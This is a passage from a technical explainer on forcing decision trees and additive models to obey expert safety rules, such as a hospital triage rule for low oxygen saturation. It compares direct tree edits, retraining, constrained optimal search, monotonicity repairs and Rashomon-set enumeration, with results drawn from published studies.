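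The same happened on a larger tree for predicting reoffending, which grew from 1,079 nodes to 3,559 and then shrank to 619. Both rules had broad premises that covered whole parts of the tree, and those parts no longer needed any tests. Rule 1 is narrow and concerns inputs the tree never used, so the hospital cannot expect a similar reduction.

### When many rules go in

Audemard and colleagues inserted up to 100 rules one after another into trees for 13 datasets. A computer found these rules by searching the training data for patterns without exceptions, so the experiment does not show how expert rules would fare. But the edit works the same way whoever wrote the rule. The amount the trees grew varied enormously.

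| Dataset | Nodes before | Nodes after | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 4 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending | 772 | 810 | 15.2 | 16.1 |
| Contraceptive choice | 449 | 689 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Credit approval | 141 | 5,325 | 12.5 | 24.2 |
| Biodegradation | 189 | 97,609 | 14.3 | 33.7 |

These are averages over ten trees for each dataset. Each insertion can create leaves that later insertions have to edit, so growth can compound. This probably happened with the biodegradation data, where about three quarters of the insertions changed the tree. The reoffending data has only 11 inputs, most of them yes/no, and the long paths in those trees had probably already determined whether most of the rules' conditions held.

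Predictive performance stayed the same or improved on all 13 datasets. The researchers treat 50 nodes as the limit for a tree that people can understand. Only four of the 13 trees started under that limit, and all four stayed under it. Readability was not a goal of the work, and a tree with 97,609 nodes is too large for anyone to read. A hospital with two or three rules and a small tree has a much easier model to read, although its 31 nodes already take some patience.

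### A direct edit compared with retraining

Huang and colleagues, whose format for rules the hospital uses, tested a direct edit against retraining. They begin by sorting a tree's paths into three classes. For the fever rule above, these would be:

- paths that test none of the rule's inputs, such as the two for patients with a heart rate above 110;
- paths that test at least one of them and are compatible with the rule, such as the path to the "ward" leaf for feverish patients;
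- paths that test at least one of them and exclude the rule, such as the path to "home".

Paths that exclude the rule need no change, because no case that meets the rule's premise can follow them. Every other path must end in a leaf that gives the rule's conclusion. Paths that do not are called "unlearned", and their leaves are the violating leaves.

Their direct edit can insert the rule at a leaf or higher up in the tree. The algorithm starts at a violating leaf and climbs towards the top while every path through the current node is unlearned and the part of the tree below it does not test all of the rule's inputs. It then randomly picks one of the nodes it has passed and inserts one condition of the rule there. In their experiments, a condition is a narrow range around a single value, so it takes two tests, one for each end of the range. Inputs inside the range go to a new leaf with the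 rule's conclusion, and all others continue to the old part of the tree.

Each insertion therefore adds at most two levels, and the algorithm never edits the same path twice for one rule, so a rule adds at most two levels to the tree's depth. Climbing also reduces the number of insertions. A tree for recognising handwritten digits had 3,130 unlearned paths on average, and fewer than four insertions fixed them all. Huang and colleagues count three new nodes for each insertion because inputs below the range and inputs above it both continue to the same old part of the tree. In an ordinary tree, that part would have to appear twice. Their tables report depth but not the number of nodes, so we can't tell from them how much a person would have to read.

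The alternative is to retrain the tree on added examples of the rule. For each unlearned path, the algorithm takes a random training record that follows it, changes the record just enough to meet the rule's premise, labels it with the rule's conclusion, and adds it to the training data. It then trains a new tree and repeats the process until no unlearned paths remain or it reaches a set number of rounds. For Rule 1, it might take the record of a healthy 30-year-old, lower the saturation to just under 90, raise the breathing rate to just over 30, and label the result "intensive care".

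The researchers tried both methods on six datasets with 20 random rules each. To measure how often a tree followed a rule, they changed the test cases to meet the rule's premise and counted how many times the tree predicted the rule's conclusion.

| Dataset | Rule obeyed before | Test accuracy before | Accuracy after direct edit | Accuracy after retraining | Depth before | Depth after direct edit |
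|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.368 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 4 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | 0.472 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 5 | 7 |
| RNA sequences | 0.582 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 20 | 22 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.093 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 20 | 22 |
| Motor faults | 0.101 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 20 | 22 |
| Malware | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.653 | 20 | 22 |

With either method, obedience was 1.000 on every dataset. The direct edit changed test accuracy by at most 0.001, while retraining changed it by up to 0.008. The edit was also faster, taking 18 seconds on the digits dataset compared with 255 seconds for retraining. Retraining did not make the four deepest trees any deeper, because they were limited to 20 levels. But it made small changes throughout the tree, so staff who knew the old tree would have to read the whole new one.

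The difference was larger with several rules. For these tests, Huang and colleagues used random forests, which are collections of trees that decide by vote. On the motor faults, obedience after retraining fell from 1.000 with one rule to 0.985 with three, 0.922 with five and 0.889 with nine. On the malware data, it was still 0.998 with nine rules. With the direct edit, obedience stayed at 1.000 in every test and accuracy hardly changed, but the edit can add as many as two levels per rule, so nine rules could add 18.

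An obedience of 0.889 would be useless for a safety rule, because about one in nine patients who met a premise would get the wrong decision. Coste-Marquis and Marquis explain that even with a simple decision tree, adding a corrected example to the data and retraining does not guarantee that the new tree gets that example right. Repeating the process until no unlearned path remains, as Huang and colleagues do, would be safer, but it is not guaranteed to finish.

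### What random rules can show

These experiments are good evidence that the direct edit makes a model obey a rule, but much weaker evidence of how much a medical rule would reduce the model's accuracy or increase its size.

A computer, not an expert, wrote each rule by choosing some of the inputs at random, giving each a random value from its usual range, and picking a random conclusion. This is a demanding test of whether the tree follows a rule, because the conclusion often contradicts the data. But experts choose premises that matter, whereas a random combination of values may not describe any real case.

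A bigger problem is that the direct edit inserts only one of the rule's conditions on each unlearned path, so a single tree enforces a broader rule than the one stated. If the algorithm chose the saturation condition at all three violating leaves of the triage tree, the tree would have 13 nodes and a depth of 3, instead of 19 and 4. But it would send everyone with a saturation below 90 to intensive care, including people with chronic lung disease whose saturation is normally 89 and who are breathing calmly. The obedience score would still be 1.000, because every case in that test meets both conditions.

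Ordinary test accuracy could reveal the mistake only if enough test records meet the single condition. Very few would in these experiments because the ranges were so narrow. A condition like "saturation below 90" covers far more people than "saturation very close to 86.2".

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that wider ranges do reduce accuracy more. They required a forest to give the same answer for every input within a set distance of a chosen record, and checked this with many random inputs (for example 50,000) around each of 200 records. The direct edit achieved full obedience on all six datasets. Retraining achieved between 0.932 and 1.000, partly because each added example covers a single point and not the range around it. However, the direct edit lowered test accuracy from 0.710 to 0.694 on the malware data and from 0.952 to 0.947 on breast cancer. Both losses are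 small, but the larger is about 16 times the biggest change in the table above.

Inserting the whole premise avoids the over-broad rule but makes the tree deeper. A case must pass a test for every limit in the premise before it gets the conclusion, and each test adds a level. Three conditions with a lower and an upper limit each could add as many as six levels at a leaf. Rule 1 adds only two because it has two conditions with one limit each. This matches the bound of Huang and colleagues by coincidence, since their bound applies to one condition with two limits.

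### Why a forest can manage with one condition per tree

Huang and colleagues use partial rules because they are mainly interested in forests. Suppose a triage forest has 101 trees. The algorithm edits 51 of them, just over half, giving 26 the saturation condition and 25 the breathing condition.

A patient with a saturation of 86 and 34 breaths a minute meets both conditions, so all 51 edited trees vote for intensive care and win, whatever the other 50 do. A patient with a saturation of 88 and 16 breaths a minute meets only one condition, which guarantees 26 votes for intensive care. If at least 51 of the other 75 trees vote for the ward, the patient goes there. The forest therefore always follows the full rule, but it doesn't send everyone who meets just one condition to intensive care. The extra votes could still send a patient there who was already a close call.

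The results fit this argument. With one rule in a forest of 100 to 300 trees, obedience reached 1.000 on all six datasets, and the direct edit left test accuracy the same to three decimal places. Over 500 random repetitions, accuracy also varied much less for forests than for single trees. But a forest of 101 trees is too large for anyone to read, so a hospital that chose a single tree for its readability cannot use this remedy and has to insert the rule's whole premise.

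The same methods can also embed harmful rules. Huang and colleagues prove that extracting an unknown rule from a forest is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Other ways to retrain

*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses a more careful version of retraining. The program creates new records that lie between records meeting a rule's premise and other similar records, and labels them with the rule's conclusion. It then trains a new model and keeps the new records only if they improve a score that combines agreement with the rules and accuracy on all other cases. If too few real records meet a premise, the program drops some of its conditions to find more starting points, but every new record must still meet the full premise.

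In tests on eight datasets, this worked better than just relabelling the records that broke the rules, and the gain was largest when no training record met any premise. It still helped with as many as 20 rules. The models were forests, boosted trees and logistic regression, not single readable trees. Each rule covered 5% to 25% of the data, whereas Rule 1 covers 0.2%. The score lets the program give up some agreement with a rule for more accuracy elsewhere, so the program treats the rule as a preference. That seems reasonable for a new lending policy, the paper's example, but not for Rule 1.

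A hospital could also retrain just one part of the tree. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) suggest climbing from the leaf to the nearest node with records on both sides of the expert's condition, inserting the condition there, and rebuilding everything below it. They have not tested this. The method would ensure that the tree checks oxygen saturation, but the rebuilt part would still learn its decisions from the records, which may not contain enough severe cases.

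### Pruning can undo the work

Many learning programs prune a tree by removing branches that do not improve accuracy on a separate set of records. Huang and colleagues pruned their forests this way, using ordinary records that had not been changed to meet the rule. After pruning, compliance with rules added by retraining fell on four of the six datasets, to 0.886 on the motor faults and 0.948 on the digits, for example. Compliance with rules inserted by the direct edit stayed at 1.000 on all six.

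Pruning would probably do more damage to the edited triage tree. The researchers warn that pruning easily removes tests inserted at the leaves, which is where Rule 1 went. If the separate set has 1,000 records, about two of them will meet the premise of Rule 1. If neither reaches a particular chain, removing that chain simplifies the tree without lowering its measured accuracy. The hospital should therefore finish all ordinary pruning before it inserts any rules. After that, it can safely remove only branches that no patient can reach, or tests that lead to the same decision either way.

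## Training the model so that it obeys the rules from the start

Editing an old tree leaves its original tests in place, even if a different arrangement would satisfy the rules with fewer nodes. A hospital that still has its records can instead train a new tree and restrict the search to trees that obey the rules. Exact methods, which search all trees up to a given depth, either return the best tree that obeys the rules or prove that none exists within that depth.

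### Why greedy learning cannot promise obedience

A greedy learner chooses each test before choosing the ones below it. Whether a branch obeys Rule 1 depends on its leaf's decision and every test above that leaf, so obedience cannot be checked when the learner chooses the tests at the top of the tree. Tests on oxygen and breathing also come out low when the learner ranks tests by how well they separate the outcomes, because so few records meet the rule's premise.

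Some greedy programs check constraints as they build the tree. The one in Chokki and Frénay's *ChatDT* checks the user's constraints at every split and puts a leaf there if they fail. This works for a depth limit, because stopping early keeps the tree within the limit. It is the wrong response when a split breaks Rule 1, because an early leaf covers a larger region, which is more likely to contain patients who meet the rule's premise. Users can also type commands, for example to put a chosen input and threshold at a chosen node, and 22 people from a data science course rated the program's usefulness at 6.27 out of 7. A physician could use these commands to place tests for oxygen and breathing, but none of them sets the decision at a leaf.

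Another approach grows the tree freely and then prunes it until it obeys the rules. Nanfack points out that pruning usually leaves the top tests unchanged, so it misses better trees that start with different tests. A greedy learner can always finish with the edit from the previous section. This guarantees that the tree obeys the rules, but makes it larger, just as it did there.

### Writing the rules into the search

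The exact problem is to find the tree with the fewest errors on the training records, among all trees that respect the depth limit and the rules:

$$\min_{\text{depth}(T)\le d}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[T(x_i)\neq y_i]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_j(x)\Rightarrow T(x)\in A_j\ \text{ for every rule } j \text{ and every possible } x.$$

As before, $P_j$ is the premise of rule $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of decisions it allows. As when editing a trained tree, checking each leaf once is enough to confirm that the tree obeys the rule. For each leaf, either its decision is in $A_j$ or some test on its path excludes $P_j$.

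An integer program can express this directly. It is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers linked by linear inequalities. In Nanfack's encoding, a variable $\nu_{i,c}$ equals 1 if leaf $i$ gives decision $c$, and 0 otherwise. Other variables describe the path to the leaf. In slightly simplified form, $\theta^{\text{no}}_{i,s}$ equals 1 if the path includes test $s$ and takes its "no" branch. Let $s$ be "saturation below 90", $b$ "breathing rate above 30" and $h$ "hospice order on file". Rule 1, with its exception for hospice patients, and Rule 2 then each need one inequality per leaf:

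$$\nu_{i,\text{intensive care}}+\theta^{\text{no}}_{i,s}+\theta^{\text{no}}_{i,b}+\theta^{\text{yes}}_{i,h}\ \ge\ 1$$

$$\nu_{i,\text{ward}}+\theta^{\text{no}}_{i,h}\ \ge\ 1$$

A leaf satisfies the inequality for Rule 1 if it sends patients to intensive care, or if its path has established a saturation of at least 90, a breathing rate of at most 30, or a hospice order. If the tree may also test saturation at 94, a "no" to "below 94" also excludes the rule's premise, so the inequality needs a term for it. Omitting that term would rule out some trees that obey the rule, but it would not make the tree unsafe.

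Nanfack's list of constraints does not include rules like these, and the encoding conflicts with them because it requires every leaf to assign the majority decision of its training records. If past staff sent 12 of the 20 breathless patients to the ward, a leaf holding just those 20 could not assign intensive care. The hospital should drop that requirement, because minimising errors already produces the majority decision wherever the rules leave a choice.

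The rest of the program tracks which leaf each record reaches. It has one variable for each record and leaf, equal to 1 if the record reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise, so 10,000 records and ten leaves need 100,000 variables. The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the error. It then fixes variables one at a time to 0 or 1, and discards any combination of fixed values whose lower bound is higher than the error of the best tree found so far. If the hospital stops the solver early, the best tree so far may not be optimal, but it still obeys every rule.

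Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, so the running time can grow very quickly as the tree gets deeper. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that solvers for such programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. They still describe scale as an important challenge.

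### Constraints on which tests a tree uses

Researchers have long put other kinds of constraint into tree learning. The survey by Nanfack and colleagues groups them by what they restrict: the structure of the tree, such as its depth; the inputs, such as their order, cost or monotone effect; or particular records, such as two patients who must share a leaf. Early exact methods could handle only a few of these. *Learning Decision Trees with Flexible Constraints and Objectives Using Integer Optimization* (Verwer and Zhang, 2017) let users add constraints explicitly, for example against discrimination, and could start the solver from a tree that another method had learned. But none of the four later exact methods that Nanfack and colleagues compared could limit the cost of the tests or keep a threshold within a range that experts consider sensible.

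*Learning Customised Decision Trees for Domain-knowledge Constraints* (2023), a later paper by the same three researchers as the survey, presents a broader framework. It uses the encoding above, and a second version chooses thresholds for continuous inputs automatically. An expert can require that one input come before another on every path, that an input appear somewhere in the tree, that two inputs never share a path, or that the tests on any path cost no more than a set amount.

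Nanfack's thesis tries this on small medical datasets, with trees of about six leaves. For survival after breast cancer surgery, the tree had to test age before the number of affected lymph nodes. For diabetes, it had to use the number of pregnancies, because diabetes during pregnancy can lead to diabetes later. The third dataset, which is similar to the triage example, covers whether patients go home, to a ward or to intensive care after surgery. Its constraint limited the use of temperature readings.

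| Dataset | Training accuracy, no constraint | Training accuracy, constraint | Test accuracy, no constraint | Test accuracy, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer survival | 80.97% | 78.53% | 68.31% | 73.26% |
| Diabetes | 81.90% | 79.57% | 68.89% | 74.40% |
| After surgery | 85.00% | 83.33% | 56.67% | 66.67% |

Training accuracy fell in every case. This must happen if the solver finds the best tree both with and without the constraints, because constraints can only remove trees from the search. Test accuracy rose, which suggests that the constraints kept the trees from fitting noise. But each result comes from a single split of the data, and the percentages correspond to about five patients in the cancer data, 14 in the diabetes data and three in the surgery data. The results are therefore poor evidence that sensible constraints improve accuracy, though they are good evidence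 that such constraints need not reduce it much.

In *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, Hong and Chen (2026) let an expert sort the inputs into groups and assign a group to each level of the tree. A hospital could allow only vital signs at the top and only laboratory results below. Their integer program searches for the single best path rather than a whole tree. A path's score is the number of records it covers, minus ten for each one it misclassifies.

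They used 15 public datasets, mostly medical, with 62 to 1,000 complete records each. They ran the experiments on a computer with 8 GB of memory. In one experiment, they compared a search over all inputs with searches that restricted each of two levels to either categorical inputs (such as sex) or numerical ones. The solver had a nominal limit of ten minutes. The table compares the unrestricted search with one that allowed only a categorical test followed by a numerical one.

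| Dataset | Records | Time, all inputs | Score | Time, categorical then numerical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 297 | 1,233 s | 31 | 23 s | 31 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 215 | 978 s | 99 | 5 s | 99 |
| Thoracic surgery | 470 | 924 s | 39 | 21 s | 42 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 520 | 23 s | 151 | 1 s | 130 |
| Liver disease | 579 | 1,421 s | 75 | 6 s | 45 |

The restriction made every search in the table faster. For thoracic surgery, it also gave a better path, because the unrestricted search ran out of time. But for diabetes and liver disease, the restriction ruled out the best path, which lowered the score. The groups came from the type of data, not from an expert, so the experiment shows how much time a restriction can save but not whether medical groupings would fit the data.

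These constraints control which tests appear in the tree and where, but not its decisions. A tree could test oxygen at the top, as required, and still recommend sending a breathless patient home, so Rule 1 still needs its own inequality.

### Checking rules one subtree at a time

Dynamic programming is often much faster than integer programming, which can take hours on medium-sized datasets even at depth three. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023) describes the scalability of dynamic programming as orders of magnitude better. Once a test has divided the records, the best subtree on one side usually does not depend on the other side, so the algorithm solves each side separately, stores the answer and reuses it whenever the same subproblem recurs.

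The method provably works if and only if three conditions hold. First, the cost of a choice may depend only on the records at that node and the tests above it. Second, swapping a subtree for a better one must always improve the whole tree. Third, if a subtree violates a constraint, every larger tree that contains it must also violate that constraint, so that the algorithm can discard the subtree at once.

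Rules 1 and 2 meet these conditions, because each leaf can pass or fail on the tests above it and its own decision. Let $D$ be the records that reach a node, $F$ the answers on the path so far and $A(F)$ the decisions that no rule still forbids for some patient on that path. The smallest number of errors with $d$ levels left is then

$$E(D,F,d)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\min_{c\in A(F)}\ \text{errors of decision } c \text{ on } D & \text{if } d=0\\[6pt] \displaystyle\min_{t}\ \big[E(D_t,F\cup\{t\},d-1)+E(D_{\bar t},F\cup\{\bar t\},d-1)\big] & \text{if } d>0\end{cases}$$

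where $t$ ranges over the possible tests, and $D_t$ and $D_{\bar t}$ are the records that answer yes and no. If $A(F)$ is empty, the error is infinite and the algorithm discards the path.

The hospital has to check three details. First, a program that stores answers by the set of records alone may reuse the wrong subtree. If no record at a node has a saturation below 90, an oxygen test there doesn't change the set of records, but only the path with the test has excluded Rule 1. So the program must also store what the path has settled about the rules. Second, the method of van der Linden and colleagues needs yes/no inputs, so somebody has to choose the candidate thresholds in advance. The list must include 90 and 30, or the nearest tree that obeys the rules will have to enforce a broader rule, for example by cutting at 92. Third, if the program sets a minimum leaf size, the hospital should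 exempt leaves that a rule requires.

Constraints that compare the two sides of a tree are harder to handle. If a bank wants to approve men and women at similar rates, a subtree that favours men may be acceptable because the other subtree favours women. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore keep a set of candidates for each subtree and drop only those that another candidate beats on every measure. The sets can grow large, but the search is still exact.

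### When no tree is shallow enough

A tree can always satisfy a single rule by giving every patient the decision that rule requires. Satisfying rules 1 and 2 together takes at least one test, because no single decision suits both groups. The smallest tree that satisfies both rules sends hospice patients to the ward and everyone else to intensive care, which would be impractical in a hospital.

Now suppose the physicians add two demands. Nobody with a temperature above 40 °C may go home, and a patient with normal measurements and no hospice order must go home. The four rules do not contradict each other. But the path to any "home" leaf has to exclude three different groups:

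- hospice patients, which takes a test for the order;
- patients who meet the premise of Rule 1, which takes a test of saturation or breathing;
- patients with a temperature above 40 °C, which takes a test of temperature.

No test can do two of these jobs, so a "home" leaf needs at least three tests above it. The original triage tree has depth 2, and no tree of that depth can obey all four rules, however many records the hospital collects.

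At depth 3 an obedient tree exists:

```
hospice order on file?
├─ yes: ward
└─ no:  temperature above 38.5 °C?
        ├─ yes: intensive care
        └─ no:  saturation below 90?
                ├─ yes: intensive care
                └─ no:  home
```

The tree is poor because its path to "home" has no room for heart rate or age. A 72-year-old with a heart rate of 125 and no fever goes home if the oxygen reading is fine. The branch for feverish patients has room for one more test, which is not enough to check that Rule 1 doesn't apply and also use heart rate. A tree with a depth limit can therefore satisfy the rules but have almost no tests left to make it accurate.

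If several rules forbid a decision and no two concern the same input, any leaf with that decision needs at least one test for each rule. A physician can work this out on paper before anybody runs a solver.

When the solver reports that no tree exists, the hospital should check the result of the conflict test. If the rules failed, no tree of any depth can satisfy them. If they passed, a deep enough tree always exists, provided the candidate thresholds include those in the rules, and the hospital can raise the depth limit, drop a rule or move some rules outside the tree. If the solver runs out of time instead, a tree may or may not exist. For the rest of the example, the hospital drops the two extra demands and keeps only Rules 1 and 2.

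### Monotone requirements

Physicians often know the direction of an effect without knowing a threshold. They may be sure that a lower oxygen saturation should never lead to less care, if all else stays the same. A model is monotone if it respects such directions everywhere. Ordering the decisions from home to ward to intensive care, and turning each input round if necessary so that higher values are worse, the requirement is

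$$x \preceq x' \ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\le f(x'),$$

where $x \preceq x'$ means that no input is higher in $x$ than in $x'$.

The original triage tree is already monotone. Raising the heart rate, temperature or age never reduces the level of care, and changing the oxygen saturation has no effect. The tree still breaks Rule 1, because a monotone model may ignore an input. Monotonicity can make a rule easier to check, however. If the mildest patient who meets the premise of Rule 1 goes to intensive care, then so does every sicker one, so the physicians only have to check the mildest case. This works only for inputs where the direction holds. Very low heart rates and temperatures are also dangerous, so it would be wrong to require the model to treat higher values as worse across the full range.

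For trees with one input per test, a program can check monotonicity by comparing pairs of leaves. Two leaves break the requirement if

1. some patient in leaf $t$ is no worse on any input than some patient in leaf $t'$, and
2. leaf $t$ nevertheless gives more care than leaf $t'$.

The program checks the first condition by comparing the lowest corner of $t$ with the highest corner of $t'$. If an input has no required direction, the ranges of $t$ and $t'$ on that input must overlap instead, because its value has to stay the same.

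Suppose a retrained triage tree sends feverish patients with a heart rate up to 110 to intensive care, and is otherwise unchanged. A 50-year-old with a temperature of 39.2 and a heart rate of 100 goes to intensive care, but the same patient with a heart rate of 125 goes only to the ward. The pair test catches this. A learner that looks at one test at a time can miss it, because within each half of the tree the worse side of every test gets more care, and patients with faster hearts may well get more care on average. Al Sadawi and Feelders give a similar example in *Monotone Oblique Decision Trees*, where every split respects the direction but the whole tree does not. Because the leaves that break the rule can lie in different subtrees, a monotone requirement also does not fit the simple form of dynamic programming.

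Al Sadawi and Feelders repair such trees after training by adjusting the leaf predictions as little as possible, weighting each leaf by its number of records, until no pair of leaves breaks the requirement. If a leaf with 30 records predicts a risk of 0.6, and a leaf for sicker patients with 70 records predicts 0.4, both get the weighted average of 0.46. This moves the predicted risk for 30 patients from above 0.5 to below it. A hospital would probably rather raise the lower prediction than average the two. When two neighbouring leaves end up with the same yes/no answer, the method merges them and checks again, so the repair can make the tree smaller.

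The measured loss of accuracy from repairing a tree depends heavily on how the tree was grown. Al Sadawi and Feelders trained trees on artificial data with a known monotone pattern and some noise, using tests that could combine several inputs in a weighted sum. With six positively correlated inputs and 150 training records, unconstrained trees reached an accuracy of 0.86. Repairing them afterwards cut it to 0.61. When training allowed only positive weights in the tests, the repaired trees reached 0.87. A weighted sum with mixed signs runs against the required directions, so the repair has to give both sides of the test the same prediction. Ordinary one-input tests cannot have mixed signs, and with only two inputs the repair made almost no difference.

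Al Sadawi and Feelders expect enforcing monotonicity to improve accuracy only when training data are scarce, because a model trained on many records will usually be monotone already if the true relationship is monotone. This assumes the records show the true effect. The pneumonia records did not show that asthma is dangerous, so training on more of them would not have corrected the models.

### What neurologists thought of monotone rules

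Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, tested whether experts care about monotonicity. They trained rule lists to screen for early dementia using a patient's age, education and answers to two short memory and reasoning tests. Without monotonicity constraints, the lists sometimes treated a wrong answer as a sign of health. One classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

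The researchers changed the learner so that it ignored any test in the wrong direction. For a list with two possible decisions, this is enough to make the whole model monotone, because a decline in the patient's condition can only stop a "normal" rule from matching or make an "impaired" rule start to match. The same change does not guarantee a monotone tree, because a tree uses both answers to each test.

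Over 50 random splits of the data, with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing, the constrained lists were 90.7% accurate and the unconstrained ones 90.6%. The constrained lists were also slightly shorter, averaging 4.30 tests against 4.65. The unconstrained lists averaged 2.13 tests in the wrong direction. When the researchers reversed all the directions, accuracy fell to 88.1%, so the choice of directions did affect accuracy.

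They then showed two neurologists 16 lists of each kind in random order and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to use each one. One neurologist's average rating rose from 3.25 without the constraints to 5.56 with them, and the other's rose from 0.25 to 2.38. Their ratings were more strongly related to the number of wrong-way tests than to the length of the list.

This study is very small. The neurologist who gave the higher scores had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its aim was to produce comprehensible rules. The other did not know the project's aims and also preferred the constrained lists, but gave them an average of only 2.38 out of 10. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018) reports the same pattern on dementia and on a second dataset about the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were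 at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

The more recent *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) also used clinicians' expectations, collecting them in a survey about prostate cancer and adding them to a prediction model as constraints. One problem it describes is that predicted survival might not fall steadily as the cancer stage rises, with everything else fixed.

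### Editing the curves of an additive model

Additive models are easier to correct than trees in one respect, because a physician can change the curve for one input without changing the others. If no term combines that input with another, making its curve monotone makes the whole model monotone in that input.

Wang and colleagues built a program for this called GAM Changer, first as a prototype shown at two workshops for physicians and then as a full system in 2022. It displays a curve as a row of short flat steps. The user can select steps and level them, draw a straight line through them, delete their effect or make them monotone with the smallest possible change. The program shows how each edit affects accuracy, including for subgroups such as women, and keeps a history so users can explain or undo their edits.

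In one session, a physician and three other researchers edited the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. Predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, so they raised it to match the risk of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients whose records they had loaded, and it lowered accuracy by 0.0004 because two who had survived now counted as high risk. They also smoothed a jump of almost five percentage points between ages 86 and 87, and removed the protective effect that the model had assigned to asthma. Patients with asthma now get an average risk, although the true effect may well be harmful.

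The physician edited a model of childhood sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients, so that risk increased with breathing rate once the rate was clearly above normal for the child's age. The physician chose this over a straight line, which would have hidden a plateau that fits milder lung diseases such as bronchiolitis. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, even though most such readings are probably errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues said a large hospital would adapt the edited model for use.

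A curve editor makes it easy to change a model based on opinion, and people's opinions differ. In a test with seven data scientists, one model gave loan applicants with almost no debt a lower score than it gave those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense because such applicants may have no experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another participant preferred retraining to manual edits because they considered it more objective.

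Rule 1 is harder, because it joins two inputs and must hold whatever the others are. Take a model that sends patients to intensive care if their score is at least 0:

$$\text{score} = -2 + f_1(\text{saturation}) + f_2(\text{breathing rate}) + r$$

Here $r$ is the total from all other inputs and can lie anywhere between −3 and 3. Suppose that $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 0 for healthy values, and that they add $a$ for a saturation below 90 and $b$ for a breathing rate above 30. To obey Rule 1 even when $r=-3$, the model needs $a+b\ge 5$, so at least one of the two symptoms must add 2.5 or more. A patient with only that symptom and an average $r=0$ then scores at least 0.5 and goes to intensive care. Editing the two curves can therefore enforce the rule, but it also sends many patients to intensive care whom the rule does not cover.

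An interaction term, which depends on both inputs, solves this by adding a fixed amount $w$ only when saturation is below 90 and breathing is above 30. If the learned curves have $a=b=1$, the lowest score of any patient who meets the premise is $-2+1+1-3=-3$, so $w=3$ is just enough. A patient with one symptom and $r=0$ still scores −1 and stays out of intensive care. For larger models, we likewise add up the lowest value each curve can take within the rule's premise and set $w$ to cover any shortfall. The rule then holds on every possible input, and a reader can see the term as a rectangle on a heat map.

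### Choosing among trees that are almost equally good

Many different trees often predict almost equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set. Pazzani and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a parallel computer found more than 25,000 trees that fitted a set of 20 examples perfectly. If a Rashomon set is large enough, one of its trees may already obey the rules.

The usual definition starts from a cost that combines errors and size:

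$$C(T)=\text{share of errors}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves}.$$

The set contains every tree whose objective value is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the lowest possible value. The sets are enormous. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) notes that ten yes/no inputs and a depth of four can give more than a trillion trees.

The program SORTD lists the trees from best to worst, so a user does not have to finish the list or choose $\varepsilon$ well in advance. At each test, it keeps one sorted list of subtrees for each side. It combines the top entries of the two lists to get the best tree, then finds the next best by moving one step down either list and taking whichever combination has the lower total score. If the left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 and the right ones 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better, the best total is 0.20,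 followed by 0.42 and then 0.50. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than the previous leading program, which finds the same trees but in no useful order.

If the hospital checks the trees in order, from best to worst, for leaves that violate the safety rules, the first tree that passes is the best rule-following tree for that cost and depth, the same tree a constrained search would find. But billions of trees that break the rules may come before it.

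The penalty on size is a bigger obstacle to Rule 1 than accuracy, because the rule affects so few records. Suppose the best tree has an error of 10% and four leaves, with a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ per leaf. Its objective is 0.14, and a tolerance of 5% admits trees up to 0.147. Adding a leaf without reducing the error raises the objective to 0.15, which is above that limit. The set may therefore contain no tree that obeys Rule 1, even though a slightly larger tree would obey it.

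*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) approximates the set with far less time and memory than earlier programs need, and regularly recovers almost all of it. The hospital checks each tree separately, so it can still find one that obeys the rules in an approximate set, but finding none would not prove that none exists. *ArborEnum* (2026) works with continuous inputs, whereas earlier methods usually had to reduce each measurement to a few coarse thresholds. This makes it more likely that a tree in the set splits on oxygen at the right value.

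Some questions can also be answered without listing any trees. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) deals with plans that depend on a tree's predictions. Its algorithm searches for the best-scoring tree under which the current plan would miss a target. If that tree lies outside the set, the plan meets the target under every tree in the set.

Vidal and Ferry argue that when many models perform alike, people can choose among them based on other requirements without giving up performance. If the hospital can state a rule exactly, adding it as a constraint is more direct than hoping that a long list of trees contains one that obeys it. The list is more useful for preferences that physicians find hard to put into words, such as which questions a tree should ask first. Physicians could give the solver Rules 1 and 2, have it find the hundred best trees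 that obey them, and pick the one that makes the most sense on the ward.

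## Keeping the rules in a separate layer in front of the model

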